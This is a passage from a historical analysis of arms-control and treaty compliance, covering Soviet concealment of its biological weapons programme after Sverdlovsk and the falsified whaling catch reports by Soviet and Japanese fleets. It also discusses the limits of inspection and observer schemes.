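Meselson and colleagues went to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The hospital files were missing, so they used an official list of the dead, gravestones, interviews with survivors and relatives, and the notes of local pathologists who had kept tissue samples. They mapped where each patient had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city, and livestock had died along the same line further south. Weather records showed that the wind blew in that direction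 on 2 April 1979. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in 1994, concluded that an aerosol from the facility had caused the epidemic.

This is strong evidence of where the spores came from, because contaminated meat sold around a city would not produce cases in a straight line downwind of an army compound. But the team estimated that the facility had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores, an amount that a purely defensive laboratory might have held. Only people who had worked in the programme could say what the building was for.

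### What the defectors added

By the mid-1980s British and American agencies had a good deal of intelligence suggesting that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme. Kelly (2002), a British microbiologist and weapons inspector who took part in the visits to Soviet sites, calls it "an impressive catalogue" in *The Trilateral Agreement*. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judged the 1970s reports they could read "meager and often of dubious value" and those from the 1980s only somewhat better, though an unknown number are still classified. Whatever its quality, the intelligence did not lead presidents and prime ministers to act.

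In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He could explain what his institute did and how its work fitted with that of other institutes, whereas a satellite photograph might show only a large building with unusual ventilation. Because the legality of a biological laboratory depends heavily on its purpose, his testimony did more to establish a violation than any earlier intelligence.

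A defector may exaggerate to please his hosts, and Pasechnik knew Biopreparat's institutes much better than the military laboratories. But he had described specific rooms and machines at specific sites, so visitors could check his claims. According to Kelly, later visits confirmed his account of the sites they covered, which gave the British and Americans more confidence in what he had said about the rest.

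A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, reached the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. As a former deputy director of Biopreparat, he had a wider view of the organisation than the first defector. He had also been on the Soviet side during the first foreign visits in 1991, and he confirmed that the hosts had deceived the visitors. Some claims about the programme in the 1990s were wrong. Alibek's memoir, for example, helped to spread a report that the Soviet Union had prepared germ warheads for its SS-18 intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that it had never completed or tested such a system.

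### What the leadership knew

Neither defector had sat in the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. The best evidence of what its members knew comes from Vitaly Kataev, who worked in the Central Committee's defence industry department and preserved many of its papers. The *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* describes diaries beginning in 1974 and files on the elimination of chemical and biological weapons. The journalist David Hoffman used the collection for a book, and *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) introduces translations of eight documents.

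A note from December 1989, two months after Pasechnik's defection, records a high-level decision to keep blaming natural causes for Sverdlovsk, while hinting that the military compound might have been involved. In January the Foreign Ministry sent fifteen officials a draft resolution that proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident, and that an exchange would contradict all the Soviet Union's statements that it had never had biological weapons. The next day the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the wording as "unfortunate" and ambiguous. Kataev and another Central Committee staff member complained that Karpov had "no right to disclose" the information even to the fifteen officials.

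These papers show that several ministers knew about and took part in the concealment, but they do not fully establish what Mikhail Gorbachev knew. Leitenberg writes that Politburo documents prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme while he was denying it to Western leaders, and that the Politburo had been discussing the programme since November 1986. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role unclear until 15 May 1990, when Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, wrote to Gorbachev about the programme. Leitenberg and Hoffman agree that Gorbachev knew from then on, and most of his denials to Western leaders came after that date.

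Internal papers can also contain lies. Zaikov's letter gave a very selective history of the programme, and Leitenberg found that military officials habitually misled Gorbachev and the Politburo. A historian with only the letter would underestimate what the armed forces were doing. The papers also could not help anyone enforce the convention at the time, because researchers did not obtain them until 2006.

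In 1986, governments were negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, and Soviet officials expected it to bring foreign inspectors onto their territory. The Politburo therefore discussed destroying the stocks of biological weapons while keeping the rest of the programme. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, and destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. The prospect of inspection under another treaty mainly affected the evidence that inspectors would find most easily, while advanced research continued.

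### Protests and denials

Accounts differ on when Britain and the United States first confronted Moscow with what Pasechnik had told them. Leitenberg dates their joint protest to mid-March 1990, and Hoffman dates it to 14 May. Hoffman is almost certainly right. He cites the notes of Alexander Bessmertnykh, the deputy minister who received the two ambassadors. Zaikov wrote his letter to Gorbachev on 15 May, and Leitenberg himself counts the later appeals from May. The U.S. State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989) records that, a year earlier, an American official called in a Soviet diplomat to deliver the American answer to a Soviet request for information about U.S. biological activities.

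On 17 May, Secretary of State James Baker raised the matter with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and handed him a paper setting out what the Americans knew. They were driving to see the monastery at Zagorsk, a town that also housed a military virology institute. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true but would check. President Bush spoke to Gorbachev privately at Camp David on 2 June. At the end of July, officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft an answer, and on 1 August Shevardnadze told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." Biopreparat and the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons projects, had written the formal reply to the protest. Alibek later recalled that when he delivered the reply, Karpov said he knew none of it was true.

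Between May 1990 and July 1991 American and British leaders, ministers and ambassadors pressed Gorbachev and Shevardnadze as many as fifteen times to close the programme, without success. By then detection and attribution were both almost certain, so under the decision model the failure would be due to a small penalty or a large benefit. The penalty was certainly small. Britain and the United States kept the dispute out of the newspapers and did not want to weaken a leader who was agreeing to German reunification and large cuts in conventional and nuclear forces. Gorbachev was also facing food shortages, independence movements and a challenge from Boris Yeltsin, and he may not have been able to make the armed forces comply even if he had decided to close the programme.

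Under this pressure, Gorbachev invited American and British experts to Biopreparat sites in 1990. Diplomats then spent months negotiating the length of each visit, the team's size, the boundaries of each site, the rules for recording and even the visitors' vaccinations. The delay gave the institutes time to clean up and rehearse their cover stories. In January 1991 the team toured four institutes, all of which Pasechnik knew well.

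At Obolensk the hosts refused access to the plague laboratories and some test chambers, citing quarantine rules that Kelly calls spurious. At Koltsovo technical staff admitted that they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, at Pasechnik's former institute, the hosts said the milling machines were for grinding salt and the explosive test chambers were for agricultural projects. The visitors could not examine documents, the two sides disagreed over sampling, and the visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived. They found no weapon or written order, but they could compare the explanations with the equipment, and several were inconsistent with it.

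### Yeltsin and the Trilateral Statement

When Yeltsin took power in Russia in January 1992, the United States pressed him to admit publicly that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme, and he did. In April he issued a decree ending it. He promised British and American leaders that he would dismiss the officers who had run it, but he left them in place, and they were advising him to continue the programme.

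New defectors reported that the work had not stopped. The British and American governments protested again in August 1992, and in September officials of the three countries met in Moscow and issued the Trilateral Statement. Russia said in the statement that it had ended offensive research, dismantled production lines and closed test facilities. It agreed to let Britain and the United States visit any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets, and they agreed to accept Russian visits in return. Six working groups were to handle other matters, including exchanges of scientists and confidential accounts of past programmes. Leitenberg reads the statement as a commitment to open the Defence Ministry's facilities too, but the three governments never agreed how such visits would work.

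Their first joint exercise, in November 1992, was a Russian commission of inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. The British and American observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission found nothing wrong with the institute's current work, but the observers considered the inquiry superficial.

British and American teams then visited four Russian sites, between 5 and 16 October 1993 and between 10 and 21 January 1994, as a minister later told the UK Parliament. The teams had to give only 24 hours' notice, which was almost none at such remote sites, though they sometimes gave a weekend. The limit of four sites was a more serious restriction, because two of the plants shared their grounds with other organisations that the teams wanted to see. The Russians defined a "site" by its legal ownership and would open the building next door only if the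 teams gave up another site. Even so, at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk the teams saw signs of military work after 1975: large-scale production areas in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers, and space for lines to fill weapons.

In early 1994, Russian teams made return visits to two plants of the drug company Pfizer, a US government animal disease laboratory, and Evans Medical, a vaccine company in Liverpool. Russia believed that Evans made anthrax. Government advisers helped Evans prepare, and it easily answered the Russian requests and showed that it had never done banned work, though it had once packaged anthrax vaccine that another agency had produced. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer's business, but they alarmed the whole American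 pharmaceutical industry.

Gorbachev made his first invitation without asking for anything in return, but by late 1990 his officials were demanding reciprocal visits. Kelly came to see this as the first step in eroding British and American confidence. Reciprocity allowed Moscow to answer questions about its own sites with accusations about Western ones. When Soviet inspectors toured old American weapons facilities in December 1991, they saw derelict filling lines and claimed that the United States had a mothballed capability. Kelly also conceded that reciprocity kept the process going. Soviet directors whose secret institutes had to admit foreigners would have found one-sided inspections even harder to accept.

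In 1994 the negotiators turned to "rules of the road" for future visits, including a two-day limit and agreed objectives for each one. Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their own former programmes. Russia's presentation, in October, fell well short of what they had expected. Russia also asked for access to American military medical laboratories in other countries. Leitenberg holds that Russian negotiators deliberately made the talks fail between 1993 and 1996. Kelly partly agrees, but he also blames a lack of collective resolve, and notes that the talks ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which Washington never answered. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can more easily make talks fail when the other side has more urgent business.

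### Sites that opened and sites that stayed closed

Foreigners got much better access through aid than through the inspections. The Soviet collapse left Biopreparat's institutes short of money, and the United States and the European Union paid them to do civilian research. According to Leitenberg, these programmes gave foreigners access to the institutes of Biopreparat and the Agriculture Ministry, and assurance that the work there had become legitimate. Hardly any weapons knowledge seems to have spread abroad. About ten to twelve specialists are known to have gone to Iran, none of them from Biopreparat's four main institutes. Kazakhstan, which had inherited a huge anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, let American specialists in and had the plant dismantled with American money.

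The Russian Defence Ministry's three main laboratories, in Kirov, Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk) and Yekaterinburg, were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg testified in 2014. The anthrax had escaped from the Yekaterinburg facility in 1979. The state funded all three laboratories, so they did not need foreign grants, and their commanders had the most to hide.

Donors were therefore paying institutes that already had a strong reason to change. Kelly observed that Obolensk had converted to civilian work because of the economic downturn, not arms control, and that many senior directors who had taken part in the illegal work were still in their posts. He also thought the exchanges and aid had built some confidence but had rarely revealed much about past programmes or verified that Russia was now complying. Leitenberg, writing twelve years later, was more satisfied about the civilian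 institutes. Both agreed that outsiders could not say whether offensive work had stopped at the military laboratories.

### Complaints without investigators

The convention has complaint procedures, but Britain and the United States preferred private diplomacy throughout. Article V commits members to consult one another about problems, if necessary at a special meeting of all the parties. Article VI lets a member that suspects a breach complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. The Soviet Union had a veto there, as Russia does now, so a complaint about Biopreparat would have failed.

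The special meeting has been little more effective. Cuba called one in 1997 to accuse the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, and the members could not reach a conclusion. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, Article VI has been used once, in 2022, when Russia asked the Security Council to investigate a debunked story about weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only China supported the request. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

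The UN Secretary-General can also investigate reported uses of chemical or biological weapons, a power that the Security Council endorsed in 1988. But because the power is limited to investigating use, it would not have covered secret production or, probably, an accidental leak like the one at Sverdlovsk.

Members tried to fill the gap by negotiating a verification protocol from 1995 to 2001. The draft would have required them to declare certain facilities, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence and commercial secrets, an example of the trade-off between transparency and security. The chairman had already weakened the text to meet American demands, and many American allies thought it the best they could get. According to *Chemical and biological weapon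 developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002), other governments knew that Washington disliked the draft, but few expected it to reject the negotiations as well. That December, on the last afternoon of a review conference, the United States proposed disbanding the negotiating group. *Left in Limbo* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that the delegates suspended the conference for a year, which was unprecedented.

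Kelly lists the drug industry's anger over the 1994 visits among the reasons the United States rejected a wider system of inspections. If he is right, the attempt to expose the Soviet programme helped to defeat a system that might have exposed later programmes.

The visits in Russia support both sides of the argument over the protocol. A few experts, briefed by a defector and backed by two governments, toured suspect sites without finding conclusive proof, so routine visits by a less well-informed international body might achieve even less. But those experts had to negotiate entry to every room because Russia had no prior legal duty to let them in, and they still saw enough to contradict the official account. Evans Medical's experience also suggests that an innocent site can clear itself without revealing its secrets if it prepares.

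### Accusations and talks in 2026

The US State Department has assessed every year since 2021 that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme in breach of the convention. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports one of these assessments, which also named China and North Korea. The compliance report issued in April 2025 (U.S. State Department, 2025) again addressed Russia's compliance with the convention, along with that of China, North Korea and Iran. The department publishes little of its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how much its conclusions rest on new intelligence and how much on Russia's refusal to open its military laboratories or account for past work.

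Russia acknowledged the Soviet programme for a few years under Yeltsin, then went back to denying it. FAS notes that by 2012 Russia officially maintained that no offensive programme had ever existed, and Russian law had made it a crime to disclose information about it. More recently, Russia has responded mainly with accusations. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Russian Defence Ministry said newly declassified American documents supported its claims about laboratories in Ukraine. The ministry pointed to a map of laboratories that had studied the pathogens behind plague, anthrax and Ebola. Public health laboratories also study these pathogens, so the map does not show a violation, for the same reason that the leak at Sverdlovsk did not. Much of the American money for these laboratories came from the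 programme that had earlier paid for conversion in Russia.

In October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries asked the UN Secretary-General to review his mechanism for investigating the use of chemical and biological weapons (Sputnik, *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism*, 2026). Earlier that month the State Department had formally asked Moscow for more information about a reported plague scare in Russia (Knox, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*, 2026). Like the Carter administration in 1979, the department could request information but had no right to send investigators.

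For four years, a working group of the convention's members has been discussing how to strengthen it. The group covers seven areas, including compliance and verification, transparency, national implementation, and a mechanism to review new science. At the August 2026 session, delegates made progress on the science mechanism but remained divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation. The last five days of negotiation began in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In an opening video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

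The delegates were discussing only a path towards stronger verification measures, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, and any recommendations would go to a review conference in 2027. Both the group and the conference decide by consensus, so Russia, the United States or any other member can block the recommendations.

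## Soviet whaling: secret catch records compared with official reports

Soviet whaling left much better evidence than the germ weapons programme did. For about thirty years, state fleets killed whales that international rules protected, and officials sent false catch figures abroad. But the fleets also kept more accurate figures for their ministry and scientists, in reports that stayed secret until after the Cold War. Researchers have since compared the two sets to estimate how much of the catch of each species the government hid.

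### Rules that governments enforced on themselves

Fifteen governments, including the Soviet Union's, signed the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) in Washington, and it took effect in November 1948. It created the International Whaling Commission, in which each member government has one vote. A three-quarters majority can amend the convention's schedule, which specifies the species whalers may kill, the permitted seasons and waters, and the minimum lengths. An amendment does not bind a government that objects to it in time.

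The schedule limited the combined Antarctic catch of all members' factory fleets, at first to 16,000 "blue whale units" a season. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The convention did not let the Commission divide this limit among countries, so the fleets raced one another to fill it.

A fleet had a factory ship, where crews processed the carcasses, and up to 25 smaller catcher boats that hunted the whales. Every factory ship had to carry at least two inspectors so that inspection could continue day and night, but the government whose flag the ship flew chose and paid them. The same government sent the catch figures to a statistics bureau in Norway, prosecuted offenders, and told the Commission about any infractions its inspectors had reported. Nobody from another country had a right to come aboard and check. An inspector might catch a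 private company breaking the rules, but the Soviet state owned its whaling fleets, so its inspectors and whalers had the same employer.

### What the secret reports contained

Alexei Yablokov, an adviser to President Yeltsin, made the deception public in November 1993 at a conference of marine mammal scientists in Texas. Several Soviet biologists had kept the real data, including Dmitri Tormosov, who had saved records of more than 57,000 individual whales (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, 2011).

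*Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) estimates that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them. (The figures in the paper's own tables add up to about 1,600 fewer for each total.) The estimates draw on the Commission's annual reports, Soviet publications, declassified industry reports from Russian archives, and interviews with former whalers and scientists. The table gives some of the results.

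| Whales | Killed | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 48,721 | 2,710 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 3,368 | 4 |
| Blue, Antarctic | 13,035 | 3,651 |
| Sperm, Antarctic | 116,147 | 74,834 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 44,960 | 52,931 |
| Right, North Pacific | 681 | 11 |
| Sei, North Pacific | 7,698 | 11,363 |

The Soviet Union reported only about one in eighteen of the humpbacks it killed in the Antarctic. In two seasons, from 1959 to 1961, two of its fleets took about 25,000 humpbacks there, and shore whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close for lack of whales. Some of the humpbacks could be hunted legally. The International Whaling Commission's *Schedule to the International Whaling Convention, 1946* (1961) notes that the Soviet Union, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom had objected to some new restrictions on hunting humpbacks, which therefore did not bind them.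 But every government had to report what it caught, and Ivashchenko and Clapham count any infraction as illegal unless the government reported it.

The official figures were too high for fin whales, and for sei whales in the North Pacific, probably because officials recorded illegal catches as legal ones to make the totals credible. Subtracting total reported catches from total kills therefore understates the falsification. In the North Pacific the Soviet Union killed at least 190,183 whales and reported about 169,600, or 89 per cent of that number. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, in *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, warn against treating this percentage as a measure of honesty, because many of the whales were reported with a false species, sex or length.

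These false details also misled the Commission. Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales in the North Pacific but reported mostly males. The Commission concluded that whalers were killing too many males. It lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to take the smaller females, which were in fact more depleted than the males.

Even the secret reports do not always agree. In 1967 the production report of the *Dalniy Vostok*, a factory ship in the North Pacific, listed 4,785 whales, none of them blue, right or gray. Reports by the ship's scientists and inspectors listed 5,097, including 43 blue, 132 right and 124 gray whales. Somebody had hidden catches of protected species even in a secret report. After talking to people who had been there, Ivashchenko and colleagues used the scientists' and inspectors' figures wherever they had them. They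 had to estimate sperm whale catches for a few years with no surviving reports, so the totals are approximate, but no plausible error would explain the difference between the secret and official humpback figures.

### How inspectors came to serve the plan

The State Planning Committee set production targets for whaling, as it did for other industries. Workers who met their target earned a bonus of 25 per cent of their pay, and those who beat it by a fifth earned 60 per cent. A fleet's catch often became its target for the next year, so a good season raised the number of whales the crews had to kill the year after. The convention forbade bonuses to catcher crews for illegal whales, but the Soviet bonuses depended largely on gross output, and illegal whales counted towards that as much as legal ones.

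Inspectors knew about the illegal catches and recorded them. In 1966, inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* reported that 4,391 of the 6,006 whales caught that season, or 73 per cent, were caught in violation of the rules. The fleet still missed its target, which the inspectors said it could not have met with legal catches alone.

Two years later the inspectors on the same ship tried to enforce the rules, according to their report, which Ivashchenko and Clapham quote. The inspectors banned the hunting of undersized sperm whales, but the crews could find few others, and the fleet repeatedly asked Moscow what to do. Sergei Studenetsky, a vice-minister of fisheries, replied in a coded telegram that inspectors and captains should work together and do whatever was necessary to fulfil the plan. The fleet then began what the inspectors called a "large-scale extermination of undersized whales".

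Later that season two more telegrams arrived together. In one, the first vice-minister, Vladimir Kamentsev, said it was unacceptable to keep hunting whales illegally. The other, with different signatures, suggested adding 12,000 tons to the plan. The inspectors gave the captains and harpooners the strictest warnings, and for three days the fleet caught nothing. But by autumn, crews were again killing undersized whales and nursing females, and the inspectors wrote that no fine or reprimand could stop them.

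Studenetsky's telegram comes close to a direct order to break the rules. It apparently did not mention undersized whales, but it was a reply to a question about them. Kamentsev's telegram shows that at least one senior official objected, or wanted a written objection on file. Whichever of them spoke for the ministry, the ministry knew about the illegal catches, owned the fleets that made them and kept raising their targets, so the state itself was running the violation.

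Scientists protested too. In *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, a memoir published after his death, Berzin (2008) recalls condemning the whaling in reports and at meetings, and recalls that officials stamped all these documents "secret". Berzin headed the marine mammal laboratory in Vladivostok and also advised the regional censors, so he helped conceal the whaling he opposed.

Foreigners on board may have deterred illegal catches. Norwegians sailed on the *Slava*, the first Soviet factory ship in the Antarctic, for its first two seasons there, and the illegal catches began in the third. Ivashchenko and colleagues attribute this delay to the Norwegians' presence. But the new schedule applied only from July 1948, a few months before the third season, so the timing is weak evidence that the Norwegians prevented illegal catches.

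### Four fleets for a quota that two could fill

In 1958 the Soviet delegation announced a large expansion of its Antarctic whaling. Because the convention ruled out national quotas, the five countries whaling there were negotiating shares among themselves, outside the Commission. The Soviet Union accepted 20 per cent of the total catch and agreed to add no more than three fleets in seven years. It also promised to take at most 3,000 units a year for three seasons. In the same period it increased its Antarctic fleets from two to four, although two could easily have caught that many. In the 1962–63 season the actual Soviet share was about 34 per cent.

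The mismatch grew as whales became scarcer. By 1965–66 the limit for all countries had fallen to 4,500 units. The Soviet Union's 20 per cent share was 900, yet it still had four large fleets in the Antarctic.

Ivashchenko and Clapham found no sign that anybody officially questioned this at the Commission. Other governments may have assumed that a planned economy was running ships at a loss. The whaling historians Tønnessen and Johnsen later calculated that producing whale oil cost the Soviet Union 2.4 times as much as buying it, but they unknowingly used the falsified catches, which made the extra ships look wasteful.

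There were other warnings that the Soviet reports were false. In the early 1960s the Commission asked three independent scientists to assess the Antarctic stocks. In other countries' data, the catch for a given effort and the average length of the whales declined steadily, but the Soviet figures followed no pattern, so the scientists left most of them out. Sidney Holt, one of the three, recalled that a Soviet fleet captain, Alexei Solyanik, advised him not to waste much time on the Soviet figures. Soviet fleets also returned two metal tags that researchers had fired into humpbacks, and reported finding one in a sperm whale and the other in a fin whale. Humpback numbers near Australia were also falling much faster than the reported catches could explain.

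Whalers from other countries saw Soviet ships hunting out of season and complained in private. The Soviet Union said the fleets were stopping in the tropics to train harpooners. At meetings in Norway in 1960, whaling companies and officials suspected that the Soviet delegation voted for strict limits because only its competitors would obey them. They did not say so at the Commission because they feared that the Soviet Union would leave, making any agreement on catches impossible.

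The Commission also had no procedure for one government to report another's violations, and the whaling countries resisted creating one. But this does not fully explain the silence, because in the 1950s the Japanese delegation had presented documents to prove illegal catches by the *Olympic Challenger*, a fleet that the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis ran outside the Commission's rules. Accusing the Soviet Union might have endangered the agreement in a way that accusing Onassis did not.

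In the decision model's terms, detection was fairly likely, and some observers had already guessed who was responsible, but the penalty was close to zero. But nobody seems to have guessed the scale. A government that suspected the illegal killing of a few hundred whales a year had less reason to risk the agreement than one that knew about tens of thousands.

### The long argument over observers

Norway first proposed putting international observers on factory ships in 1954, according to Ivashchenko and Clapham, but the idea did not reach the Commission's formal agenda until 1957 for procedural reasons. Norway and the Netherlands then withdrew from the convention for a few years in the dispute over shares. In the meantime, the Soviet Union declined to discuss observers, arguing that a scheme would be worthless while any Antarctic whaling country was outside the convention. When that problem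 was nearly solved, the Soviet Union wanted to wait until all five governments had ratified their agreement on shares. Alexander Ishkov, the Soviet fisheries minister and commissioner, also said only people from communist countries should observe Soviet fleets.

The five governments nevertheless signed an *Agreement Concerning An International Observer Scheme for Factory Ships* in London in October 1963. Under it, the Commission would appoint at least one foreign observer to every Antarctic expedition and pay each of them £750 a season. Only the Commission could give them instructions. Observers could examine all catch records and check the species, size, sex and number of whales. They could not interfere with the hunt, but they could report serious infractions to the Commission's secretariat at once.

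The agreement needed acceptance by all five governments, and it never took effect. The Soviet Union insisted on a larger national share before it would accept. Japan had spent heavily on British, Norwegian and Dutch fleets, mainly to acquire their shares, and refused to discuss shares again until every government had accepted the observer rules and a catch limit. Neither gave way, and the agreement lapsed after the 1965–66 season. Later talks stalled over whether one scheme should cover both ships and land stations, as the Soviet Union wanted. The Commission accepted a scheme in 1971, and it started in 1972.

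The Soviet Union seems to have resisted international inspectors because they would have reduced its catch, although each of its objections was reasonable. A rule that leaves out a major competitor is unfair, and land stations killed whales too. The evidence is a secret report on the 1961–62 season by Berzin and two colleagues aboard the *Sovetskaya Rossiya*. It cited data from an official whaling meeting in Moscow, according to which 60 per cent of the whales that Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken in violation of the rules. The scientists predicted that the fleets would lose all these whales if international inspectors were aboard. Humpbacks, which made up 2,176 of the ship's 5,046 whales that season, would disappear from the catch, and the crews would have to rely mainly on sei and sperm whales.

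The delay therefore greatly benefited the Soviet Union. In the 1964–65 season alone, while the signed agreement was not in use, its four Antarctic fleets killed 1,018 blue, 4,489 humpback and 350 right whales, all species the Commission had protected by then.

### What the observers changed

Large-scale illegal whaling stopped at about the time the observers arrived, and it had not been declining before that. In 1971–72 three Soviet fleets in the Antarctic took 2,134 blue whale units, more than twice their quota, as well as 11,221 sperm whales. Soviet officials had also resisted observers for years, which suggests they expected observers to make cheating much harder.

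But the observers were not the only reason illegal catches fell. In 1972 the Commission lowered the minimum length for sperm whales, so many whales that would have been illegal to kill the year before were now legal. It also replaced the blue whale unit with separate limits for each species. And by then there were few humpbacks left to kill.

Some cheating continued under the observer scheme. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell report in *New data on Soviet blue whale catches in the eastern North Pacific* that Soviet fleets killed 17 blue whales off Washington and Oregon in the summer of 1972, the scheme's first in the North Pacific. Blue whales had been fully protected there since 1966. Two Japanese observers, a government supervisor and an officer from Japan's Antarctic whaling ships, were on the factory ships at the time. They reported a total of eight undersized whales and no serious infractions.

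An honest observer could have missed some of the blue whales. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, a catcher boat that had killed a protected whale radioed ahead so that the factory ship's crew could distract the observer for the half hour they needed to cut it up. Hiding the whales this way must have been harder on 22 August, when the fleets killed five blue whales.

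In other cases the observers apparently cooperated. In 2009 Mikhalev, a former Soviet whale biologist, and two colleagues presented evidence that illegal whaling and false reporting continued well after 1972 with the observers' complicity. Brownell, Ivashchenko and colleagues, in *Implications of SC/61/IA 20*, blame the way the scheme chose its observers. The Soviet Union and Japan exchanged observers, and each government paid the ones it nominated. The Soviet Union was also selling whale meat to Japan at sea, so Japan profited from the catches its observers were supposed to check.

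### Testing the lengths of sperm whales

In *Stretching the truth*, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016) found evidence that Japan also hid violations. They compared Japanese catch reports with the true records that Tormosov had saved from one Soviet fleet, the *Yuri Dolgorukiy*. Both countries hunted sperm whales in the Southern Hemisphere, and until 1972 neither was allowed to kill any shorter than 11.6 metres. Female sperm whales are much smaller than males and rarely grow that long.

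From 1960 to 1971 the Soviet fleet killed 5,536 females, of which 153 (2.8 per cent) were of legal size. Japan reported 5,799 females, of which it said 5,686 were of legal size (98.1 per cent, although the paper's abstract gives 98.5). Japan recorded 88.5 per cent of its females as between 11.6 and 12.0 metres long. Natural lengths spread out around an average, as they did in the Soviet records, rather than clustering in the half metre just above a legal limit.

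Clapham and Ivashchenko considered innocent explanations for the difference between the Japanese and Soviet figures. The two countries might have hunted in different places, but both took nearly all their females north of 50 degrees south. Japanese gunners might have picked out larger whales, but Soviet crews wanted large whales too, because they counted more towards the target. The researchers' earlier North Pacific comparison matched place and time more closely. For part of August 1969, Japan reported 30 times as many legal-sized females as a Soviet fleet in the same area, according to PBS's *Study suggests Japan falsified whale hunting data during the 1960s*.

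After 1971, the share of female whales that Japan reported as longer than 11.5 metres fell to 9.1 per cent. Clapham and Ivashchenko take this as a sign that observers made cheating harder. They may be right, but the minimum length had also fallen to 9.2 metres, so nobody had a reason to record a 10-metre whale as 11.6 metres long. The drop is therefore good evidence that the earlier lengths were false, but much weaker evidence that observers made cheating harder.

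A test like this can detect false reporting without anyone boarding a ship or seeing the other side's secret records, though those records make the result far more convincing. In 1964 the Commission's own scientists pointed out that suspiciously many whales, especially sperm whales, were reported as being at or just above the minimum length. Attendees at the next year's meeting heard of "massive evidence" that whalers were breaking the length rule on a large scale, but the Commission took no action.

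The test can detect falsified numbers, but it cannot establish whether a gunner, a company or an inspector changed them, or whether the Japanese government knew. It also cannot detect whales left out of the reports altogether, as most of the Soviet humpbacks were. A careful cheat who expects the test can invent lengths that look natural.

The results also help explain why the observer exchange was weak. The two countries competed for the same whales, so each had some reason to expose the other. But a Japanese observer who reported Soviet violations could expect Soviet observers to report Japanese ones, and both countries would then have lost part of their catch, so it was safer for both to stay silent. An observer from a country with no whaling fleet could have reported either country without that risk.

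The unused 1963 agreement would have solved only part of this problem, because its observers also had to come from whaling countries. But any of its five members could ask to put its own observer on any foreign expedition, so two governments could have kept each other's secrets only if the other three chose not to send observers.

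## Japan's research whaling: what a court could and could not settle

Japan hunted whales in the Antarctic openly. The government announced its targets, issued the permits, reported the catch and let shops sell the meat, so outsiders could find the hunt and show who was responsible without defectors or secret archives. The dispute was about the hunt's purpose. Japan called it scientific research, which the whaling convention exempts from its limits, and critics called it commercial whaling under another name. The case is therefore a contested exemption, and in 2014 it became one of the few cases of alleged non-enforcement to reach an international court.

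### The moratorium and Article VIII

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985–86 season. This *moratorium* had no end date, though the Commission promised to reconsider it by 1990. Japan objected in time but withdrew its objection in 1986. According to Australia, it did so because the United States was threatening trade sanctions. The moratorium began to apply to Japan after the 1986–87 season. The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) recounts that Japan started a research programme in the Antarctic the next season.

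Article VIII of the convention lets any member government give its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it "thinks fit". Killing whales under such a permit is exempt from the rest of the convention. The government has to report its permits, and since 1979 it has had to submit proposed permits to the Commission's Scientific Committee before issuing them, but the committee can only comment. The article also requires whalers to process the carcasses as far as practicable and leaves the proceeds to the government, so selling the meat is legal.

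An earlier whaling agreement, from 1937, contained a similar clause. As long as governments allowed large-scale commercial whaling, nobody had much reason to abuse a research permit. The moratorium made the permits far more valuable, although Article VIII itself did not change.

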